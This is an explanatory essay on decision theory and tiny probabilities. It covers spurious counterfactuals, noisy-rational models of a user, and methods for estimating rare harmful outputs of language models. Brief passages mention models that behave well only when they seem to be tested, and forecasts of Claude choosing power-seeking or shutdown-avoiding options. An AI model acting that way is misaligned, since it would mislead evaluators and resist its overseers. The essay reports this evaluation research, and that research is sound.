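Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today. He can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast, so it merely repeats the first. A forecast based on his past breakfasts would treat the order as if it were someone else's and not up to him.

Hájek also objected that an agent's probabilities would vanish when it began to deliberate and reappear when it finished, although it had learned nothing in between. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. For example, a detective who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it may now be thinking over new evidence. Reporting her as 75% confident would be misleading, but no other number would be right until she finishes thinking.

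Liu and Price admit much depends on the meaning of words. A phone could predict the guest's order from his history while he was still making up his mind. They don't count the phone as part of the agent, since it isn't responsible for his decision, but they allow that someone else might. They also think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about vocabulary, because Joyce treats a half-formed intention as a belief and Levi does not.

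Transparency is a good description of how people normally decide, but an engineer could still put a predictor inside an AI agent. The agent's planner could then look up a probability for its own next act. Whether this number counts as the agent's own probability seems less important than whether the planner uses it to evaluate the options.

### The five-and-ten problem

The danger is clearest in a puzzle about an agent that can reason about its own program. The agent can take either $5 or $10 from a table and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Jeffrey's ratio is then undefined for taking the $10, because that choice has probability zero. If the program treats the undefined value as zero, the $5 looks better, so the agent takes it and its prediction comes true. Because it never sees the result of taking the $10, it can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

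The agent can make this mistake even if it accepts only what it can prove. In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million". Suppose an agent searches for a proof of the sentence S, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof, and the $10 if it runs out of time.

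1. If S has a proof that the agent can find, the agent takes the $5.
2. If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, which makes the first half of S true. It does not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
3. The agent knows its own program, so it can carry out this reasoning itself and prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
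5. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is to infer what the $10 is worth from a statement that is true only because the agent won't take the $10. Researchers call such statements spurious counterfactuals.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that an agent searching for one odd sentence isn't trying to maximise anything, and that without a time limit it would either take the $5 or run forever. The time limit deals with the second objection, but the first is fair. A more natural agent would look for any proof of the form "the $5 brings x and the $10 brings y" and take the better option. It does well if it first finds the proof that the $10 brings $10. It can still go wrong if it finds a spurious proof sooner, so its behaviour depends on the order it searches in.

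### What the remedies cost

Giving the $10 a small positive probability is not enough to make the agent take it. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the $10, and that nine times out of ten the cause would be a fault that also made it drop the money. Taking the $10 then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent still takes the $5. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* likewise argues that uncertainty does little to help, and that an agent shouldn't infer how good an act is from the circumstances in which it can imagine itself choosing that act.

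A designer can instead use forced exploration, making the agent act at random now and then. Since the random acts have nothing to do with faults, the agent soon learns that the $10 is worth $10. But experiments can be harmful. If Alice's assistant books the harasser's hotel on one trip in a hundred just to see what happens, it lowers her utility by an average of 10 per trip.

Exploration can also mislead the agent when somebody is predicting it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers a predictor that rewards the agent for being likely to take the $5. Suppose it pays a bonus of $100 times the probability that the agent takes the $5. The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so the bonus in any round is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The agent finds that taking the $10 always earns $5 more, and learns to take it nearly every time. It ends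 up with little more than $10 a round, whereas an agent that reliably took the $5 would get $105.

Reinhard Selten's trembling hand, which he introduced into game theory in 1975, needs no actual experiments. The theorist assumes that each player has a tiny chance of choosing any option by accident, works out the best choice, and then lets that chance shrink to zero. Hájek notes that these chances include the players' probabilities for their own slips. The answer depends on which accidents become rare fastest, and the method gives no rule for deciding this. If a harmless slip has probability ε and the fault that makes the agent drop the money has probability ε², the $10 is worth 10ε / (ε + ε²), which approaches 10 as ε shrinks. If the two probabilities are swapped, its value approaches zero.

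Popper's approach, which takes conditional probability as basic, is more direct. The agent can assign a probability of 1 to getting $10 given that it takes the $10, even if it is certain that it won't. Rabinowicz points out that this also suits people who accept the strong thesis, because an agent can have probabilities for outcomes given its acts without having any for the acts themselves. Spohn recommends a model by Peter Fishburn that gives each act its own probability distribution over outcomes.

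Popper's axioms do not make the agent choose sensible probabilities, though. If taking the $10 has probability zero, they also allow the agent to be certain that taking it would yield nothing. And if the agent has proved that its program outputs "take the $5", this is a mathematical truth, and the statement that the program outputs "take the $10" is a contradiction. Given a contradiction, Popper's axioms assign every statement a probability of 1, so the agent can no longer compare the options.

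Causal decision theory calculates the value of an act without using P(act), the probability that the agent will do it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes this value as U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full description of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes Lewis's warning that the formula must use P(K) and not P(K given A). If the agent is confident that it would get whatever it took, it values taking the $10 at 10, however sure it is that it won't take it.

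The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a similar approach for programs. For each act, the agent considers a copy of itself that must perform that act, and then acts like the copy that does best. The copy that must take the $10 does take it, so the statement "if the copy takes the $10, it gets nothing" is false.

The same distinction matters for systems trained to imitate people. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a model can draw false conclusions if it treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose a model learned from records of a human assistant who knew what each client wanted, and who booked the nearby room for 90% of those who cared about the walk and 10% of those who cared about the price. The model gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 for Alice, then books the nearby room roughly at random. If it conditions on this booking as though the assistant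 had made it, its probability that she cares about the walk rises to 0.9, although it has learned nothing about her. If it treats the booking as an intervention, something it did to the world, the probability stays at 0.5 until Alice reacts.

A causal rule looks like the best of these remedies for most of what an assistant does, because designers can find out what a booking leads to without considering how likely the assistant was to make it. But somebody has to supply the right dependency hypotheses. An agent that starts out convinced the $10 is a trap, and so never takes it, won't discover its mistake under this rule either.

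Act probabilities can also re-enter through P(K). The man in Damascus needs to know how likely Death is to be in Aleppo, and he can't work that out without considering where he himself is likely to go. Hájek concludes that causal decision theory needs act probabilities in such cases.

Causal agents can also do worse when a predictor is good at anticipating their choices. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already inside. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take both boxes average $11,000, while those that take only the closed box average $990,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and the dispute remains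 open.

### When the human slips

The assistant can still assign probabilities to Alice's choices. Spohn and Levi object only to an agent predicting what it is deciding, and the assistant is not deciding for Alice. It needs a model of how her choices depend on her preferences.

The simplest model assumes that the human always chooses what is best for her. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee and that coffee is worth 1 more than tea. Over ten days she chooses tea nine times and coffee once. Under this model, the one coffee is impossible if she prefers tea, and the nine teas are impossible if she prefers coffee. Her choices therefore have probability zero under both hypotheses, so conditioning on them is undefined.

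The result can be worse with a third hypothesis. Suppose the assistant also assigns a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that Alice likes both drinks equally and chooses by tossing a coin. Only this hypothesis allows what she did, so its probability rises to 1. One mistake, perhaps picking up the wrong cup, has given her true preference a likelihood of zero and made the assistant certain of a false hypothesis.

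A noisily rational human chooses better options more often, but gives every option some chance. The usual version makes the probability of choosing option a proportional to exp(Q(a)/β):

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(b)/β)

Q(a) is the value of option a to the person, and the sum runs over all the options b, including a. β sets how noisy her choices are. She almost always picks the best option when β is close to zero, and her choices become nearly random as β grows.

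If β is 1 and tea is worth 1 more than coffee, Alice chooses tea with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, and coffee with probability 0.27. If coffee is worth 1 more, the probabilities are reversed. Each tea therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the tea hypothesis by e (about 2.718), and each coffee divides them by e. Nine teas and one coffee multiply the odds by e⁸, so if the assistant starts from even odds, it ends with odds of about 2,981 to 1 that Alice prefers tea. If she likes both equally, the probability of this sequence is 1 in 1,024, about a sixteenth of its probability under the tea hypothesis.

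The conclusion depends heavily on β, which the designer has to choose or estimate.

| β | Chance of choosing tea if tea is worth 1 more | Odds for tea after nine teas and one coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | about 8.9 million to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2,981 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 55 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 2.2 to 1 |

Alice's choices alone can't reveal β, because the formula contains only the ratio Q/β. Someone who picks tea nine times in ten may prefer it slightly and choose carefully, or prefer it strongly and choose carelessly. The difference in value that best fits her choices is β × ln 9, or about 2.2β, so doubling the assumed noise doubles the estimated strength of her preference. The assistant should still bring tea when both drinks are free, but the noise it assumes affects how much extra it should pay for tea.

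The model can also assign a probability very close to the zero it was meant to remove. Suppose the assistant proposes the harasser's hotel and Alice, who is boarding a plane, approves it without reading the name. If the harasser works there, the booking is worth −1,000 to her and a veto is worth 0. With β equal to 1, the model gives her approval a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴. A program will round this to zero unless it stores logarithms, and even then no realistic amount of later evidence could offset a factor of 10⁴³⁴.

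A designer can prevent this by applying Selten's trembling hand to the human. Suppose the assistant assumes that one time in a hundred, Alice presses one of the two buttons at random. The probability that she approves the harasser's hotel is then at least 0.005, however bad the hotel is for her. If the room would be worth 10 to her, the probability is about 0.995. Her careless approval therefore lowers the odds of the harasser hypothesis by a factor of about 200, and one later veto would roughly restore them.

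Neither kind of noise accounts for mistakes that Alice makes regularly. If she prefers tea but takes coffee nine times in ten because the coffee machine is next to her desk, the assistant will give odds of 2,981 to 1 that she prefers coffee, and more of the same evidence will make it more confident. To learn that she prefers tea, it would need to include the walk to the kettle in Q and see what she drinks when the kettle and the coffee machine are equally close.

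## How very small probabilities are estimated, and how badly

So far, we have set the probability that Alice's harasser works at her hotel at one in a hundred, one in a million or one in 10³⁰ to suit the example. A designer has to estimate it, usually from past cases, calculations from a model, or people's judgement. These methods work tolerably well for probabilities of a few per cent and badly for much smaller ones.

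### Counting past cases

Suppose the assistant has booked 300 rooms for various clients and none of the bookings led to trouble. The observed frequency of trouble is zero, but a problem that affects one booking in a thousand would probably not have shown up yet. It makes more sense to ask how large the true probability p could be before such a clean record became surprising. If the bookings are independent and equally risky, the chance of no trouble in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

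(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred clean bookings therefore give an upper limit of about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.2%, roughly the level above which the assistant should stop booking Alice's room, would take 1,500 clean bookings. Showing that something happens less than once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials in which it never happens.

An agent that starts out treating every value of p as equally likely gets nearly the same answer by conditioning. After n clean bookings, it is 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, and it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to the next booking going wrong, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

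Measuring a small probability takes even more data than bounding it. A count of 100 events has a typical error of about 10, so measuring a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% takes about 100 billion trials. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when the probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of trials, the observed frequency is almost always zero and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The trials also have to resemble the case at hand. Even a large number of other people's hotel bookings provides hardly any evidence about who might be harassing Alice.

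### Calculating from a model

An engineer can multiply the failure rates of a system's parts and arrive at one in a billion without watching a billion systems. But according to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, such a number is really the probability of the disaster given that the expert's argument is watertight. The probability of the disaster itself has to include the chance of a flaw:

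P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a model gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, there is a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 10⁻³ if it is. The total risk is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶. This is a thousand times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If a more refined model gave 10⁻¹² but was just as likely to be wrong, the total would still be about 10⁻⁶. Errors in the two directions don't cancel out, because the true risk could be a million times the first model's figure but can't be more than 10⁻⁹ below it.

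Ord and colleagues concluded that the risks from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, are larger than the official estimates. They give reasons to distrust a very small official figure but do not identify any new way a collider could cause a disaster.

The weak point of the correction is the 10⁻³, a guess at how large the risk would be if the model were wrong. The total is almost proportional to that guess. If the guess were 10⁻⁶ instead, the total would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the model's figure would be roughly right.

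A second argument for the same conclusion can help more than refining the first. If each has a 0.1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both are flawed with probability 10⁻⁶, which also brings the total down to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But independence is hard to achieve, and people can easily assume it when it doesn't hold. Suppose one hotel listing in 1,000 has the wrong address, and Alice overlooks one wrong address in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that a listing is wrong and she misses it. But if she checks the address against the same listing, she will never spot the mistake, and the true probability is one in 1,000.

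The 10⁻⁴³⁴ chance that Alice would approve the harasser's hotel also comes from a model, and it holds only if the formula for a noisily rational human is right.

### Asking people

When there are few past cases to count and no reliable model, people have to estimate probabilities by judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such estimates between June and October 2022 from 169 participants, made up of experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

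The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they gave the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed the answer format and showed respondents ten probabilities for comparison, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The format could matter because a box for percentages encourages answers from 1 to 99, and few people would think of typing 0.0000067. But respondents may also have lowered their answers towards the smallest example. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested showing similar examples as percentages,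 which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The result suggests that most respondents had no stable number in mind, though it doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. If an assistant took its prior from such a survey, the layout of the form could determine whether it asked Alice before booking. The follow-up did not include the experts and superforecasters, who had spent months on these questions and may have been harder to sway.

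Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views.

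By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants had given to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
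| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about one time in 43, so the Olympiad result alone proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in AI would produce all of them. The forecasters probably gave that possibility too little weight, which skewed their estimates on every question that depended on it.

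But the forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

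The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so this record is little help in deciding whose extinction estimate to believe. Checking very small forecasts directly is impractical because, by the 3/n rule, it would take about 45 million comparable forecasts, none of which came true, to support a figure of 1 in 15 million.

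### How often does a language model fail?

Developers can at least run a language model as often as they can afford. They need to know about rare failures because people use these models so much. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will give at least one harmful answer on about 63% of days.

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, defined the problem of low-probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that returns 1 if an output has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D. This probability is too small to estimate by sampling inputs and counting how often the property appears.

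The definition needs a distribution, D, that somebody can write down and sample from. A developer could use it to estimate how often an assistant would book without permission across some range of requests, but not to estimate the probability that Alice has an enemy at the hotel, since nobody has a distribution of Alices to draw from. The choice of D also matters, because a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test will look safe on inputs that resemble tests. Wu and Hilton suggest using a D wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in use, which amounts to regularity for test cases.

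Their own experiments were much simpler. They used transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models) with only one, two or four layers. Such a model reads a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a score for each possible next token, and outputs the one with the highest score. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as jumbled English words or strings of hexadecimal characters.

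For each model and kind of text, Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by brute force, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs. They kept target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for counting to be useful. If the target never appeared in those runs, the 3/n rule would put its probability below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a bound that holds for every target.

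### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling gets round this by making the event happen more often and then correcting for having done so:

1. Change the input distribution so that inputs likely to cause the event come up more often.
2. Run the model on inputs from the changed distribution.
3. Whenever the event happens, count it as p/q, where p is the input's original probability and q is its probability under the changed distribution.
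4. Add up these counts and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose only one input causes the event, and that input's original probability is one in a million. The changed distribution produces it one time in ten, so it comes up about 100 times in 1,000 runs. Each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

A good changed distribution is hard to find. One of Wu and Hilton's methods estimates how much each token at each position raises the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more frequent. It treats positions separately, so it can miss an event that happens only when, say, the last two tokens match. Their other method moves through possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, favouring replacements that raise the target's score. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

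The changed distribution must give some probability to every input that can cause the event. The estimate leaves out any input given probability zero, much as an agent can never learn a hypothesis it gave probability zero. If a search finds no triggering input within its budget, the estimate is exactly zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to larger models and to a different source of randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one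 harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

To avoid drawing so many samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They could also blend some of the original model into the unsafe one, so that any answer the original might give could still be sampled. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless answers would normally show only that the probability was below about 0.6%.

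A precise estimate for one request may still be a poor guide to another. A separate model reworded each request 25 times, and the rewordings were not designed to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

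The correction for a flawed model also applies here, because an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated risk would be 10⁻⁴ even for a model that never did any harm. The brute-force check also used only 10,000 samples per request, so it could not confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴.

### Extrapolating from ordinary runs

Some events have probabilities that are easy to estimate, even though examples of them are nearly impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code. If one treats the code as random, the probability of getting the chosen code is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

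Quadratic logit decomposition uses a similar shortcut. ("Logit" is the technical name for a token's score.) It looks at the model's activations just before it computes the scores:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the activations from each run as a vector.
2. Find the direction in which the activations would have to move least, relative to their usual spread, for the target token to win.
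3. Split each vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two are uncorrelated.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial vectors.
5. Calculate the fraction of these for which the target token wins.

With 65,536 runs, pairing every first part with every second part yields about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the first parts avoids having to check each combination. Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one run in 10,000. Each will be large in about six or seven of the runs, but never in the same run. If the parts are independent, the method correctly estimates the probability that both are large as about 10⁻⁸. But uncorrelated parts need not be independent. If one part being large prevented the other from being large, the true probability would be zero.

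In the 2024 tests, both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a simple bell-curve fit. Wu and Hilton remained interested in quadratic logit decomposition because it doesn't have to find a triggering input. Training a model to lower this method's estimate, which is based on activations, could also reduce the risk from inputs that no search would find. By contrast, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

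Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately likely ones. Stefan Webb and colleagues applied it to image-recognition models in 2019 by making small changes to the images. Text is harder to change by small amounts, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied it to activations instead:

1. Fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary runs, and draw a population of points from it.
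2. Calculate the target token's margin at each point, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other token. The target wins when the margin reaches zero.
3. Set a threshold that some of the points pass, record the fraction that pass, and discard the rest.
4. Refill the population with copies of the survivors, and move the copies about at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
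5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

If a tenth of the points pass each round, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. A population of 1,000 points is enough for about 100 to pass each round.

Parulekar and Liu tested their splitting method on Wu and Hilton's models and texts. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu attributed these underestimates mainly to the fitted distribution, whose tails did not match those of the real activations. Splitting can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

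Even the "true" probabilities in this benchmark are imprecise for the rarest events. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ happens about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is about 48% of the estimate. Nobody has yet shown that splitting in activation space works on models of modern size.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

To compare these methods, researchers need a penalty for wrong estimates. Squared error is no good, because if the truth is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero costs only 10⁻¹⁸ and looks almost perfect. Wu and Hilton instead used Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

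loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

They also tried the squared error of the logarithms. With logarithms to base 10, the two compare as follows.

| Estimate | Squared error of logarithms | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 94.4 |
| Exactly zero | infinite | infinite |

A single zero therefore makes a method's average loss infinite, however good its other estimates are. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula that, among other things, added a small constant. But they needed the true probabilities to fit the formula, which a developer facing a real risk doesn't have.

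Parulekar and Liu proposed a penalty that stays finite at zero. It is the integral, over every probability t between the truth and the estimate, of t's distance from the truth multiplied by (t + ε)^(−α). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The designer chooses α to set how much more heavily the penalty counts an underestimate than an overestimate. If ε is ignored, the two count equally when α is 1.5, and setting α to 2 gives Itakura–Saito loss.

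The choice of error measure can change which method scores better. Suppose one method's estimates are too high by a factor of five half the time and too low by a factor of five the other half, while another's are always too high by a factor of ten. The first method has the lower squared error of logarithms (0.49 against 1), but the second has the lower Itakura–Saito loss (1.40 against 1.60) because it never underestimates.

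The same reversal occurred in the 2026 tests. When α was 1.5, splitting beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When α was 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which this setting penalizes less. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing a system for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates, while those for whom false alarms are a serious problem may prefer splitting. An assistant that uses such an estimate to decide whether to ask Alice first also has to choose which kind of error to risk.

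### From a small test to a large deployment

Before releasing a model, a developer may test a thousand queries and want to forecast the worst of the next million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made such forecasts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They started from each query's elicitation probability, the chance p that the model responds to it with the behaviour being forecast.

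1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the fraction of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these fractions.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

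Suppose the line passes through a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top query in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and because the line is straight in these scores, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, even though no query in the test came close to that.

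Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

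They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions under new system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful when no prompt in the test has pushed that probability above one half. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

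Queries that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer can still be dangerous in large numbers. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. Their forecasts of the combined risk, based on 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

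These forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when they see what works. The line also depends on only ten points. The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, while widely used models handle billions of queries.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities also took a lot of computation, so in most of their tests Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead. This misses every other way of phrasing the same information. Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, so this was a much easier extrapolation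 than the hundredfold one Jones and colleagues attempted.

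## When tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything

Estimating a probability at 10⁻¹⁰ when it is really 10⁻²⁰ does no harm if little depends on it. But an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each probability by what is at stake. If the stakes can grow without limit, they can make up for any probability above zero, however small. The agent may then give up everything else for something that will almost certainly never happen.

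### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

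Yudkowsky argued that the threat, though absurdly improbable, may not be improbable enough to offset the number of lives at stake. He considered an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a prior of about 2⁻ⁿ if the shortest program that describes it is n bits long. If adding an arrow takes ten more bits, the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. The agent might also consider the opposite possibility, that paying the stranger would kill those people, but with so many lives at stake, even a minute difference between the two probabilities would decide what the agent does.

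In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet.

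Regularity and unbounded utility together make this possible. If giving in costs c, an agent gives in whenever p × U is greater than c, where p is the probability that the mugger keeps the promise and U is the value of what he promises. Regularity makes p greater than zero, and unbounded utility means some possible U is greater than c/p. The mugging also works only if p does not fall as fast as U rises, which Bostrom's mugger ensures by getting Pascal to commit to a probability before he hears the prize.

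Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay. But he pointed out that a program built to calculate expected utilities would act on the result unless somebody worked out what was wrong with the calculation and changed the program.

### A chain of good trades

Explaining why Pascal should refuse is surprisingly hard. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

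| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

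The trades lead to fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines precisely. For any sure good v, and any probability ε above zero, there is some V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. The argument goes like this:

1. Whatever prize an agent has a chance of getting, some larger prize would make up for a slightly lower chance.
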